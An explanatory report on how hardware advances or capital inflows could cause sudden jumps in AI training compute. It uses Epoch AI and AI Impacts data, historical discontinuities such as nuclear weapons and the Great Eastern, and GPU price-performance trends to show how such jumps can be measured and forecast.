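# Sudden increases in AI computing power: how hardware advances and capital inflows could cause them, and how to forecast them

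## What AI compute is and what makes it grow

Compute is the computing power used to build and run AI systems. It is one of the main inputs to AI progress, along with data and better algorithms. The amount used to train the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from a research organization that tracks the field's inputs and outputs. This growth has been fairly steady, so forecasters tend to extend it as a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Compute could rise above this trend if a new kind of chip delivered far more computation for the same money, or if governments or investors suddenly put far more money into existing kinds of chips.

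An abrupt rise in compute would matter mainly because it could affect takeoff speed, which is how quickly AI goes from moderately useful to far beyond human ability. A takeoff over months rather than decades would leave very little time to notice and fix problems. Epoch AI argued in 2024 that compute is the best available predictor of broad AI capability, and estimated that larger scale accounted for about two-thirds of the past decade's improvement in language models. A sudden jump in compute could therefore bring forward progress that would have taken years on the earlier trend. Researchers call progress a discontinuity when it arrives abruptly and far above the earlier trend, and they measure its size in years of progress at the earlier rate. More compute would also let developers run more experiments at once and more copies of the systems they had already built. Models of takeoff differ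 on how much faster AI would then improve.

### Chips, training and inference

Computation is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Each is one addition or multiplication of numbers with a fractional part. FLOP/s is the number of operations a machine does each second. AI chips are processors that do enormous numbers of these operations in parallel. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) lists Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium as leading examples, with Nvidia's chips accounting for over 66% of the AI computing capacity in use.

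A chip's speed depends on the number format, meaning how many bits it uses for each number. Halving the bits roughly doubles the operations per second but reduces precision. Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip that the field uses as a yardstick, does about 10^15 FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers and about twice that with 8-bit numbers.

Newer chips are much faster than older ones, so the number of chips alone is not very informative. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* converts chip counts into H100-equivalents by weighting each chip by its peak speed on 8-bit numbers relative to the H100's. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as the H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. These peak speeds are theoretical, and real performance can differ a good deal.

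A large AI model needs thousands of chips working on the same job, with fast connections between them. Such a group is called a cluster and is usually housed in one data center. The largest data center that Epoch AI knows of is Colossus 2 in Memphis, which belongs to SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) and has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s.

Clusters do two kinds of work, training and inference. Training produces the model by running data through a network of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and changing them slightly after each batch to improve the output. Inference is running the finished model, for instance to answer a user's question. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to the methods behind its database, gives the usual estimate of about 2 FLOP per parameter to pass one token (roughly a word or part of one) through the model, and about 4 more to learn from it. Training therefore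 takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token. Inference takes only about 2, but it continues for as long as people use the model.

### The world's chips, one company's chips, one training run

People who say that "compute" is growing at some rate may have any of three quantities in mind, and the rates differ.

The largest is the world's compute stock, all the AI chips installed and usable at a given time. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Perhaps 16 million of those were running if a chip takes three months to install, or 12 million if it takes six.

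A single company's stock of compute is far smaller. OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at that date (plausible range 1.25 to 2.2 million), according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). It rented nearly all of this from cloud companies.

Another measure is the training compute of the largest single run, which is a total in FLOP rather than a speed. Epoch AI estimates that the largest publicly known run, which trained xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Larger runs may well exist, since the leading companies now disclose little.

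Most compute goes to something other than the biggest training run. If H100s work with 16-bit numbers at 40% of their peak speed, OpenAI's stock at the end of 2025 could have done all of Grok 4's training in a little over eight days. The world's 16 million could have done it in about 22 hours, though nobody could really spread one run over every chip in the world. In 2025, OpenAI used about half of its compute for inference and half for research and training. Epoch AI found that in 2024, most of OpenAI's research and training compute went to experiments, not final training runs.

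One of these quantities can therefore jump while another does not change. In 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1, a site with about 300,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch's estimates put that at a quarter of the compute Anthropic was using at the end of 2025. The deal added nothing to the world's stock of compute.

### An identity for training compute

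In 2022 Sevilla, Heim and colleagues set out a simple way to estimate a run's compute from its hardware: multiply the training time by the number of processors, their peak speed, and the utilization rate, which is the fraction of peak speed that the chips actually achieve. The number of chips and their speed are in turn a matter of how much money a company has spent and what a dollar buys. Putting that in gives an identity that separates the routes by which compute could rise:

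**training compute = hardware spending × price-performance × share of the stock given to the run × utilization × duration**

Hardware spending here means the total spent on all chips still in service, and price-performance means FLOP/s per inflation-adjusted dollar. If price-performance is measured for one fixed number format, such as 16-bit, the identity needs another factor to account for the format used in training. This factor is 1 for 16-bit training and about 2 for 8-bit training.

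Suppose a company has $10 billion worth of chips.

- The average dollar spent on AI chips in late 2025 bought about 1.4 × 10^12 bit-operations per second, by the estimate of Epoch AI. Dividing by 16 bits gives roughly 10^11 FLOP/s per dollar, so the company's stock is 10^21 FLOP/s, about a million H100s.
- It gives 10% of the stock to one run, which leaves 10^20 FLOP/s.
- Utilization is 40% (30–50% is typical of large runs, according to Epoch AI), so the chips really deliver 4 × 10^19 FLOP/s.
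- The run lasts 100 days, or 8.6 million seconds, and the total is about 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP.

Switching to 8-bit numbers would double this to 7 × 10^26. Epoch doesn't correct its database for precision, so the 8-bit run would count as twice as large, although an 8-bit operation may be worth somewhat less than a 16-bit one.

Doubling any factor doubles the result, but some factors can change further or faster than others. The company in the example could triple the share overnight by cancelling other work, but it cannot raise the share above 100% or utilization much above 50%, and it has little reason to train for more than about nine months. Spending and price-performance have no such limits, so they are the natural places to look for a jump with lasting effects. However, they take longer to increase compute, because someone has to make and install the chips.

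### How fast each factor grows

Most of the rates below are for the factors in the identity, and the last rows cover the two stocks and the money that funds them. For number format, Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* gives an eightfold gain over ten years, or about 1.2 times a year.

| Quantity | Growth per year (90% confidence interval) | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of frontier language models | 5× (4–6×) | Epoch AI, since 2020 |
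| Cost of a frontier training run | 3.5× | Epoch AI |
| Price-performance of chips sold | 1.49× (1.36–1.66×) | Epoch AI, since 2023 |
| Duration of a run | 1.4× (1.3–1.5×) | Epoch AI, since 2020 |
| Utilization | 1.1× (1.0–1.2×) | Epoch AI, from only 22 models |
| Number format | about 1.2× | Epoch AI, over ten years |
| World compute stock | about 3× | Epoch AI, in 2025 |
| OpenAI's compute stock | about 4× | Epoch AI, in 2024 and again in 2025 |
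| Hyperscalers' capital expenditure | about 1.7× | Epoch AI, recent years |

(Hyperscalers are the few companies that run the largest cloud data centers, and capital expenditure, or capex, is spending on long-lived assets such as those data centers and the chips in them.)

Multiplying together all the rates in the upper part of the table would count some factors twice. The cost of a run is in effect the price of a number of chips for a number of days, so it already includes spending, share and duration. Cost times price-performance gives 3.5 × 1.49 = 5.2, very close to the observed total. Including utilization and number format raises the product to about 7, outside the interval for the total. The rates come from different samples and periods, and the table is not good enough to show where the excess comes from.

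The estimates are rough, but good enough to show that money has contributed most to the growth in training compute. Because the factors multiply, their contributions should be compared using logarithms: fivefold growth is 0.70 orders of magnitude a year, growth in cost is 0.54, and growth in price-performance is 0.17. Money thus accounts for about three-quarters of the growth and better chips for most of the rest. A breakdown by physical quantities supports this. Epoch AI attributes 40% of the growth to the use of more chips in the ten largest models of their time, and 48% in the top five. It also estimates that longer training runs have contributed about a third since 2018, though run lengths growing 1.4 times a year would account for only about a fifth of fivefold growth. Epoch AI puts the limit beyond which longer runs stop being worthwhile at about nine months, and expects frontier models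 to reach it around 2027. Smaller number formats can't add much more either, now that the common formats have shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4.

There is no good time series for the share of a company's stock of compute that goes to its largest training run. OpenAI's stock has grown at about the same rate as frontier training runs, so the share has probably not changed much, but this is an inference from one company.

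The world's stock of AI computing power has grown more slowly than the leading developers' stocks. Additions to the world's stock, measured by the computing power of the chips sold each quarter, have grown 2.5 times a year since 2024, down from about 6 times in 2023, when the first wave of H100s shipped. Multiplying capex growth of 1.7 times a year by price-performance growth of 1.49 times a year gives almost exactly 2.5. If additions keep growing at this rate, growth of the stock should slow from 3 times a year towards 2.5. There are hints of a further slowdown, but Epoch AI does not find it statistically significant, and it may only be a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

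AI developers' compute can grow faster than the world's total only if their share of it rises. OpenAI and Anthropic together used perhaps 15–20% of the AI compute operating worldwide at the end of 2025. In an illustration by Epoch AI, two companies that start with 20% of the total and quadruple their compute every year while the total triples would hold about 80% within five years. After that, continuing to quadruple each year would require total AI capex to more than double annually, from a base of perhaps $1 trillion in 2027.

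### Why the total has looked smooth

Training compute has grown steadily enough that a simple extrapolation would have worked. Epoch AI started from GPT-3, OpenAI's model of May 2020, which took 3 × 10^23 FLOP to train. Growth of 4 times a year from there gives 1 × 10^25 FLOP by March 2023, when GPT-4 came out, and 4 × 10^25 by December 2023, when Google's Gemini Ultra came out. The estimates for those two models are 2 × 10^25 and 5 × 10^25. Choosing 4 times a year involves some hindsight, because a forecaster with only the data from before GPT-3 would have had to allow for anything between 3 and 7 times a year. Growth at the frontier also seems to have slowed around 2018.

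Jaime Sevilla, the director of Epoch AI, told Daniel Filan in *Jaime Sevilla on Forecasting AI*, an episode of the podcast AXRP, that he could only guess why training compute had grown so steadily. By his 2024 figures, hardware was improving by about 35% a year while training compute quadrupled each year, so the main question is why companies raised their budgets at such an even pace.

Sevilla guesses that one reason developers scale up in steps is that a very large training run can go badly wrong, and smaller increases let them find out which techniques still work at each size before spending more money on them. He took this idea from an interview with Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind.

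His other guess is that developers benefit from waiting, because a dollar will buy more training next year than it does today. GPT-2 cost about $100,000 to train in 2019, and five years later the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy trained an equivalent model for about $700. The same reasoning limits how long a training run should last, because a rival who starts later with better chips and algorithms can finish first. Sevilla recalled that something similar happened in the sequencing of the human genome.

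If he is right, the smoothness comes from commercial judgment, not from a law of technology, and a developer with a strong reason to hurry could depart from it. The inputs have been quite uneven. By Epoch AI's figures, price-performance rose by only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Training compute shows no obvious matching jump, probably because a training run uses chips bought over several years and companies choose how many of them to use.

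A modest step would also not show up in the data. Epoch AI dates a model by its release, and Sevilla told Filan that models inside the companies might be two or even four times as large as the public ones. Epoch's compute estimate for Gemini Ultra could be off by a factor of five. Its estimate for GPT-4 relies on secondhand reports, and Epoch allows estimates in that category an error of a factor of about 31 in either direction.

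## How to measure a jump against the trend

A rise in compute is a jump only if it exceeds the growth people had reason to expect. AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI might develop, developed a way to make this comparison. The group searched the history of technology, from the pyramids to superconductors, for abrupt progress to learn how likely such progress is in AI.

### The procedure

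AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes how the researchers go about it:

1. Choose a metric and collect its record values over time. A new cotton gin might change the cotton cleaned per worker per day, the cost of clean cotton and the number of injuries, all by different amounts.
2. Estimate the past rate of progress. The researchers nearly always treat a trend as either linear or exponential. They take the average rate between an early point and the last one before the possible jump, and start a new trend if the pace has clearly changed.
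3. Work out how many years of progress at that rate the new point represents, then subtract the years that actually passed since the last point.
4. Compare the result with two thresholds. A lead of 10 to 100 years is a moderate discontinuity and a lead of 100 years or more is a large one. "Substantial" covers both.
5. Judge whether the discontinuity is robust, meaning a clear departure from an established trend. If the earlier data are sparse or scattered, a new point that misses the line isn't very surprising.

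*Description vs simulated prediction* (Korzekwa, 2020) gives a simple example. The longest suspension bridge span grew from 176 meters in 1826 to 564 meters in 1929, or about 3.8 meters a year. In 1931 the George Washington Bridge beat the record by more than 500 meters. At the old rate, an increase that large would have taken over 130 years, and only two had passed, so the bridge came about 130 years early.

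Subtracting the elapsed years keeps catch-up growth from counting as a jump. If nothing improves for a century and then a century's worth of progress arrives at once, the lead is zero. The recent doubling in the price-performance of AI chips, for example, followed a slow year and a half. From the start of 2023, price-performance rose by a factor of about 2.2 in two and a half years, which is almost exactly what growth of 1.39 times a year would have produced. The doubling looks like a lead of about a year when measured from mid-2024, because that starting point leaves out the slow period.

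A metric that starts from zero is useless for this purpose. AI Impacts points out that any such metric, such as the number of scooters of a particular brand, shows infinitely many years of progress on the day the first one appears. Measuring the total computing power of all AI chips, rather than of one new type, avoids this problem.

### The formula for exponential trends

Compute grows exponentially, so its distance from the trend is a ratio. Suppose a new value is E times what the trend predicted for that date, and the trend multiplies by g each year. The lead is then the number of years that growth at rate g takes to produce a factor of E:

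**years ahead = ln(E) / ln(g)**

There is no need to subtract the elapsed years, because the prediction is already for the date of the new point.

If the last record for a training run is Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 FLOP and the trend is growth of 4.5 times a year, the trend predicts about 10^28 FLOP two years later. If a developer instead trains a model with 10^29 FLOP, the excess is tenfold and the lead is ln(10) / ln(4.5), or about 1.5 years. AI Impacts' steps give the same answer. The new run is 200 times the old record, which is 3.5 years of growth at the trend rate, and subtracting the two years that have passed leaves 1.5.

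A tenfold excess in price-performance would be a much longer lead. At 1.39 times a year it comes to about seven years. (At 1.49 times a year, the recent rate for chips sold, it is just under six.) The same arithmetic for other quantities gives:

| Metric | Growth per year | Lead if double the trend | Lead if ten times the trend | Excess needed for a ten-year lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute of the largest run | 4.5× | 0.5 years | 1.5 years | 3.4 million times |
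| World compute stock | 3× | 0.6 years | 2.1 years | 59,000 times |
| Hyperscalers' capex | 1.7× | 1.3 years | 4.3 years | 200 times |
| Price-performance | 1.39× | 2.1 years | 7.0 years | 27 times |

Whether a jump counts as a discontinuity therefore depends heavily on the metric. A chip that beat the price-performance trend by a factor of 27 would just qualify as a moderate discontinuity. If developers put the whole gain into larger training runs, training compute would be only 2.2 years ahead of its own trend and would not qualify.

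It is hard to see how training compute could ever reach the ten-year threshold. If all 16 million H100-equivalents running at the end of 2025 had trained a single model for a year at 40% utilization, they would have done about 2 × 10^29 FLOP. That is 400 times Grok 4's total, or four years of growth, and the lead over the trend would be less than four years because some of that time would have passed before the run finished. The absence of a ten-year discontinuity in training compute is therefore almost guaranteed, and a forecaster can learn very little from it. The thresholds are useful for comparing AI with bridges and ships, but for judging the effect on AI, it is better to report the excess factor alongside the years and to take even a one-year lead in training compute seriously, since it means 4.5 times as much compute as expected.

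Whether a run stands out also depends on the growth rate assumed for the trend. At 6 times a year, the top of Epoch AI's range for the growth of training compute, the trend would predict 1.8 × 10^28 FLOP two years after Grok 4. The hypothetical run of 10^29 FLOP would still stand out, at about one year ahead of the trend. A run of 2 × 10^28 FLOP would not, although it is double the central prediction. Errors in the compute estimate add to this uncertainty. An error of a factor of five, which is possible for Gemini Ultra, would by itself change the measured lead by about a year.

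### How common large jumps have been

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) covers 38 trends in 21 areas of technology. It found 88 substantial discontinuities, 39 of them large. Most came from trends too noisy or sparse to support a firm prediction, and the investigation rated only 20 of the 88 as robust. A single event can show up in several metrics, so 63 events account for all 88 discontinuities. Ten of those events produced a discontinuity that was both large and robust.

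On average, a trend had about one large robust discontinuity per thousand years, but these jumps made up 14% of the progress in an average trend.

These numbers are at best a loose upper bound for similar trends, because the researchers deliberately looked for abrupt cases. They gathered around ninety suggestions through Facebook, Quora, personal contacts and a cash bounty, and pursued those for which they could find data. A random sample of trends would almost certainly contain fewer jumps. However, the data for some trends cover only a limited period, so the researchers may have missed some jumps.

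In *A prior for technological discontinuities*, Nuño Sempere, who also independently checked some of AI Impacts' cases, made a rougher estimate from a list of 50 technologies. He judged that 4 to 12 of them (8–24%) had shown a big discontinuity. AI Impacts had already investigated eight items on the list. Sempere considered nearly all eight plausibly big discontinuities, but AI Impacts had found a discontinuity in only three. Technologies that seem revolutionary often turn out to be close to the trend once someone collects the data.

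Discontinuities are also more common in some kinds of metric than in others. AI Impacts found an average of 4.6 per trend in features of products, such as the size of ships. Measures closer to a product's purpose, such as the amount of cotton a worker could clean in a day, averaged 0.3, though there were only six of these. Price-performance is closer to the purpose of an AI chip than size or peak speed is, so the rate for features probably overstates how often price-performance jumps. AI Impacts also found no substantial discontinuities in telecommunications bandwidth, particle accelerator energy, or chess program ratings, which are fairly good comparisons for compute.

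### Nuclear weapons, the Great Eastern and superconductors

Nuclear weapons are the obvious precedent for a jump that involves both a scientific breakthrough and a large inflow of money. According to Grace's *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* (2015), by 1940 nobody had made an explosive twice as powerful as TNT for its weight. By 1945 the best explosive was 4,500 times as powerful as TNT, and by 1960 it was 5 million times as powerful. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* estimates that the 1945 jump equaled about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. Other reasonable fits to the earlier trend still give more than 3,000 years.

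AI Impacts thinks the size of the jump from chemical explosives to nuclear weapons has more to do with the huge gap between the energy in chemical bonds and the energy in atomic nuclei than with a threshold. People often cite a threshold because a nuclear chain reaction needs a critical mass of material to sustain itself. An AI chip based on different physics might also produce a jump, but only if the gap between the new physics and the old were similarly large.

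The United States spent roughly 1% of a year's GDP on the atomic bomb, spread over a few years. AI Impacts' *What's up with nuclear weapons?* suggests that this spending may have been mostly a result of rapid progress rather than its cause. Physicists came to believe around 1939 that a bomb was plausible, and if only a very expensive project could build one, there was no point in spending a little each year. A breakthrough in chips could attract capital in the same way, so a forecaster who treats a hardware jump and a capital inflow as independent events may underestimate the chance of getting both.

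The bomb was not a clear advance in explosive power per dollar, however. In 2014 dollars, producing an early bomb cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent, and the average for the first nine, including development, was about $111,000. TNT itself cost roughly $10,400 a ton. The comparison favors TNT, since its figure leaves out the casing and other parts of a conventional weapon, but it gives no evidence of a jump equal to thousands of years of progress at the earlier rate.

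AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* offers a possible explanation: people care a lot about cost-effectiveness, so they look hard for small improvements and keep finding them. If that is right, a chip could be far faster than any earlier chip while its price-performance stays close to the trend.

The Great Eastern, a British passenger ship launched in 1858, is the best precedent for a jump caused by one ambitious project. It had about six times the volume of any other ship afloat. There is no long record of the largest ships of all kinds, so AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* compares it with the Royal Navy's largest warships. Measured against an exponential trend in those warships, the Great Eastern was 416 years early by tonnage (a measure of cargo capacity) and 407 years early by weight.

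The Great Eastern's designers used iron in innovative ways, but the ship was a commercial mistake. Its first voyage to America brought in $120,000, when the company had expected $700,000. No passenger ship exceeded its length for 41 years. Sempere suggests in *Discontinuous progress in technological trends* that one person who ignores economic incentives, in this case the engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel, can cause a decent-sized discontinuity.

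A government or a very rich developer could pay for a similarly oversized training run. The run would set a record without making chips any cheaper, and other developers would not need to change their plans. They would also catch up much sooner than the shipbuilders did. If training compute kept growing by a factor of 4.5 each year, a run ten times larger than the trend predicted would be ordinary after a year and a half.

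A jump in superconductors, materials that conduct electricity without resistance when cold enough, had more lasting consequences. From 1911 to 1986, the highest temperature at which any known material superconducted rose from about 4 to 35 kelvin, and theory seemed to set a limit of about 30. In 1987 a new compound reached 93 kelvin. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature* puts this 140 years ahead of the previous trend. The jump also marked the start of much faster progress, with the record rising by 5.7 kelvin a year, compared with 0.41 before.

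### Telling a jump from a trend break

The superconductor was both a jump and a trend break, which affect forecasts differently. A one-time jump puts a metric a fixed number of years ahead of its old trend if growth then continues at the old rate, whereas a trend break to faster growth makes the lead increase every year. If the annual growth factor rises from g to h, the lead after t years is t × (ln(h) / ln(g) − 1) years.

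Suppose price-performance switches from growing by a factor of 1.39 a year to doubling every year. Its lead over the old trend then grows by 1.1 years' worth of progress annually. After a little over six years, chips deliver ten times the performance per dollar that the old trend predicted, just as they would have after a sudden tenfold jump. But in annual data, each point adds only 1.1 years to the lead, far below the ten-year threshold, so a search for discontinuities would find nothing.

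Sparse data cause the opposite mistake. If the same person had one measurement from just before the change and the next from ten years later, the second would be 38 times what the old trend predicted, or 11 years ahead. By AI Impacts' method this would be a moderate discontinuity, although price-performance had not suddenly jumped. Something similar may have happened in AI Impacts' data on book production in Western Europe, which have one point every 50 or 100 years and contain four apparent jumps of more than a century's progress. The effect of the printing press is easier to see in the growth rate, since the doubling time of production fell from 104 years to 43.

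AI Impacts has a rule of thumb for deciding when growth has changed. After one surprisingly high point, it keeps using the old trend. If the next point is also surprisingly high, it starts a new, faster trend. Because of this wait, the forecast for the period just after a real trend break will be too low.

Jumps and trend breaks tend to occur together. In AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress in history*, 15 of the 38 trends had a fairly sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. The researchers made this observation quickly and say it needs checking. Still, someone who sees a large jump in price-performance should raise their estimate of the chance that faster growth will follow, rather than only shift the old trend line upwards.

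### Wrong curves, dates and outliers

The choice of curve can change the result enormously. The Great Eastern's lead of about 400 years assumes that ships were growing exponentially, but the tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest ships fits a hyperbola better. A hyperbola rises faster and faster until it goes to infinity at a definite date, which for tonnage is about 1869. The curve passes every possible tonnage by then, so a ship launched in 1858 could be at most 11 years early. AI Impacts gets a lead of 11 years for tonnage and 13 for weight.

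The Great Eastern was still an unusual ship. Nobody built a larger one for decades, and the hyperbola soon stopped fitting the data, as it had to, because it predicts infinite size at a finite date. A curve that fits past data well can still be a poor guide to what should have surprised people.

The size of a jump can depend on whether the trend is extrapolated on a linear or a logarithmic scale. Using records for travelling around the world, Sempere found that Yuri Gagarin's orbit in 1961 was one year ahead of the trend in travel time, but 27.5 years ahead of the trend in its logarithm. The logarithm is the better choice here because the linear trend would soon have predicted negative travel times.

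Epoch AI tested several curves on the training compute of models released between 2010 and May 2024. For frontier models, those in the top ten by compute when they came out, a hyperbola fit the data worse than a simple exponential. The results for all notable models were less clear, and Epoch could not rule out some acceleration.

Mistakes about dates are easier to avoid. AI Impacts records the best thing known to exist at each date, and if its researchers know only that an advance came between 2010 and 2015, they enter it under 2015. With data centers, it is tempting to do the reverse and count capacity when a company announces it. If a developer's compute grows fourfold each year and it announces in 2026 that it will have 16 times as much by 2028, it is exactly on trend. Entering the new total under 2026 would create a spurious 16-fold jump and a spurious lead of two years. Epoch AI, which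 tracks the construction of large AI data centers with satellite images and permits, is a better source for operating dates than press releases.

Deciding which outliers to exclude is more a matter of judgment. Epoch AI's preferred fit for frontier models leaves out AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, which Google DeepMind built to play the board game Go. Most of their training compute went into simulating games to generate data, and Epoch considers them untypical of modern machine learning. Without them, the best fit is a trend that slowed around 2018 to 4.2 times a year (90% confidence interval 3.6 to 4.9). Including them in a fit with a single change of slope makes growth look faster before their release and slower afterwards, and lowers the recent rate to 3.3 times a year. A system with ten times the compute the trend predicts would then be 1.9 years ahead of the trend instead of 1.6.

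The two systems also affect whether the slowdown looks like a discontinuity. The curve that scores best by Epoch's main criterion has a sudden break in level in 2018 if they are included, but only a change in slope if they are left out. In the second case, the best curve scores only slightly better than the alternatives. Epoch is fairly sure that growth slowed, but less sure when or why. It suggests that early deep learning experiments were small compared with the hardware available, so developers could scale up very quickly until they needed large dedicated clusters, at around 10^22 FLOP. Epoch calls this early state a "compute overhang", a term that in debates about takeoff usually means hardware that is available before the software that could use it.

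Excluding outliers makes sense when estimating the usual rate of growth, but it discards cases like AlphaGo Zero, which show how far one determined developer might depart from that rate. The safest approach is to fit the trend without such cases and then measure how far each one lies above it.

The trend also depends on how the frontier is defined. *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* (Epoch AI, 2022) identified a recent "Large-Scale Era" of unusually big models. By the definition Epoch AI used then, the compute of these models grew by a factor of only 2.3 a year from 2016 to 2022. On that trend, a model with ten times the expected compute is 2.8 years ahead, nearly twice the lead it would have if compute grew by a factor of 4.5 a year.

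These choices affected the results for Google DeepMind's Gemini Ultra. Epoch AI tested whether the compute used for the model broke from the company's earlier growth trend. One statistical criterion favored a discontinuity, but a curve with a break predicted held-out data no better than a simple exponential did. Whether growth seemed to have sped up or slowed down depended on details of the statistical model. Epoch concluded that the surge in compute was consistent with the company's past trend.

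## What past changes in chips did to the supply of compute

Chipmakers have announced large gains before, so a new claim can be checked against what those gains did to price-performance. In 2017, AI Impacts estimated that computing power per dollar had grown tenfold every eight years over the previous 75 years, and tenfold every four years over the last 25 of those years. More recent estimates focus on GPUs and differ considerably.

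### Estimates of the trend

AI Impacts checked whether the long-run trend in the price of computing was still holding. Its researchers took GPUs' peak speeds and launch prices from Wikipedia, and rankings of the best-value GPUs from archives of Passmark, a benchmarking site. They found that the lowest price of 32-bit computation was falling tenfold only every 10 to 16 years.

AI Impacts' *2019 recent trends in GPU price per FLOPS* (2020) used more data, including 38,138 retail prices for 352 GPUs between 2011 and early 2020. The researchers adjusted for inflation, dropped the cheapest 5% of offers to remove errors and one-off bargains, and tracked the lowest remaining price. At the rates they found, a tenfold fall in price per FLOPS takes about 17 years for 32-bit operations, 10 years for 16-bit operations, and only 5 years for 16-bit "fused multiply-adds", in which the chip multiplies two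 numbers and adds a third in one step.

Epoch AI fitted a line through all 470 GPUs in its dataset, released between 2006 and 2021, and found that 32-bit FLOP/s per dollar doubled every 2.46 years (95% confidence interval 2.24 to 2.72). For the 26 GPUs that machine learning researchers had used, the doubling time was 2.07 years. Epoch doubts that this faster rate reflects hardware progress, because researchers may have started buying better-value GPUs. The older models they used were middling value for their time, while the newer ones were among the best.

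The most recent study, *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026), covers 102 models of the chips that matter most for AI, released from 2007 to 2025. Peak speed rose by 62% a year with 16-bit numbers and 51% with 32-bit numbers. Launch prices rose by about 15% a year, so speed per dollar rose by 41% and 31% a year. The study lacks reliable prices for roughly a third of the models.

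In a common unit, the estimates are:

| Source | What it covers | Growth in price-performance per year |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2017 | Cheapest GPUs, 32-bit | 1.15–1.26× |
| AI Impacts, 2020 | Cheapest GPUs at retail, 32-bit | 1.15× |
| AI Impacts, 2020 | The same, 16-bit | 1.26× |
| AI Impacts, 2020 | The same, 16-bit fused multiply-adds | 1.58× |
| Epoch AI | 470 GPUs, 32-bit | 1.33× |
| Epoch AI | Best-value GPU of each month, 32-bit | 1.26× |
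| Epoch AI | GPUs used in machine learning, 32-bit | 1.40× |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | Nvidia data-center GPUs, 32-bit | 1.31× |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | Nvidia data-center GPUs, 16-bit | 1.41× |
| Epoch AI | AI chips sold 2023–2025, weighted by spending | 1.49× |

### Why the estimates differ

Most of the disagreement comes from counting different kinds of arithmetic. In one project, using one method, AI Impacts got rates from 1.15 to 1.58 depending on which kind it counted. Ordinary 32-bit speed has become a particularly bad guide to how fast a chip runs AI. In Epoch AI's table of peak speeds, Nvidia's B200 of 2024 is slightly slower than the H100 of 2022 at ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, but more than twice as fast at the 16-bit matrix arithmetic that AI uses.

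Estimates of growth in 16-bit speed also differ widely, with Epoch AI finding 36% a year and Del Sozzo and colleagues 62%, because they treat matrix units, circuits that only multiply matrices, differently. Epoch fits separate trends for ordinary circuits and matrix units, so neither trend includes the jump in speed from one to the other. Del Sozzo and colleagues pool them because both take up space on the same chip and buyers care about the best available speed. The pooled rate better describes what AI developers experienced, but it is riskier to extrapolate because the switch to matrix units can happen only once.

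The estimated rates also depend on which chips and prices are used. AI Impacts used retail prices, which cryptocurrency miners pushed up in 2017, while large AI developers negotiate their own. Epoch's figure for chips sold uses estimates of what buyers paid and gives popular chips more weight. It covers only the chip or module, whereas another Epoch estimate uses one-eighth of the price of a whole eight-GPU server. Del Sozzo and colleagues did not adjust for inflation, which probably makes their rates a few points too low for comparison with the others. Without that adjustment, Epoch's 49% a year for chips sold would be 45%. Small samples are another problem, and Epoch suspects that AI Impacts' fastest rate depends on only nine data points.

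A fall in cost is also easy to confuse with a rise in performance per dollar. *The Price of Progress* (2025), a paper on the cost of running AI models, cites Epoch AI for a 30% annual fall in the cost of a given amount of hardware performance. Del Sozzo and colleagues list Epoch's rate as a 30% annual rise in performance per dollar. A 30% fall in cost is equivalent to a 43% rise in performance per dollar, so over ten years performance per dollar grows 35-fold under the first reading and 14-fold under the second.

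Most credible estimates put the improvement in AI chips' cost-effectiveness at 1.3 to 1.5 times a year. A comparison of individual chips over a longer period gives a rate in the same range. Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia's GB300 of 2025 is about 37 times as cost-effective as the P100 of 2016, or about 1.47 times a year. That period includes the introduction of matrix units, two or three moves to smaller number formats and the first rack-scale systems.

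### From CPUs to GPUs

A CPU, the general-purpose processor in an ordinary computer, has a few powerful cores. A GPU has many simpler ones that carry out the same instruction on different pieces of data. This suits computer graphics and also neural networks, which consist mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers (matrices). Early GPUs had separate circuits for particular steps in drawing an image. In 2006 Nvidia replaced them with uniform cores that could do a wider range of work, and its CUDA software let programmers use those cores for things other than graphics.

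In 2017 AI Impacts found that the cheapest CPUs it looked at cost around $0.71 per billion FLOP/s, while its best price for a GPU was $0.03. The ratio of about 24 is rough, because the CPU figure comes from a benchmark whose versions gave results that differed by a factor of five, and the GPU figure assumes theoretical peak performance. If the computing power a dollar buys grows 1.33 times a year, a 24-fold gain takes about 11 years.

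The 24-fold gain came from AI researchers starting to use GPUs, not from a sudden improvement in the chips. GPUs had been improving for years because people bought them to play games. AlexNet, the image-recognition network whose success in 2012 persuaded many researchers to switch, was trained on two GTX 580s, gaming cards that had been on sale since late 2010.

Price-performance shows neither a jump nor a trend break. Epoch AI found a doubling time of 2.46 years for GPUs, close to the 2.32 years it quotes for CPUs since 1940. Training compute does show a clear trend break. It doubled about every 20 months before 2010 and about every 6 months afterwards, according to Epoch AI's study of three eras of machine learning.

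GPUs can explain only the beginning of that faster growth. Doubling every 6 months means growing fourfold a year, compared with about 1.5 times a year before. A one-time 24-fold gain from GPUs would account for the difference for a little over three years. After that, developers had to buy more chips and run them for longer.

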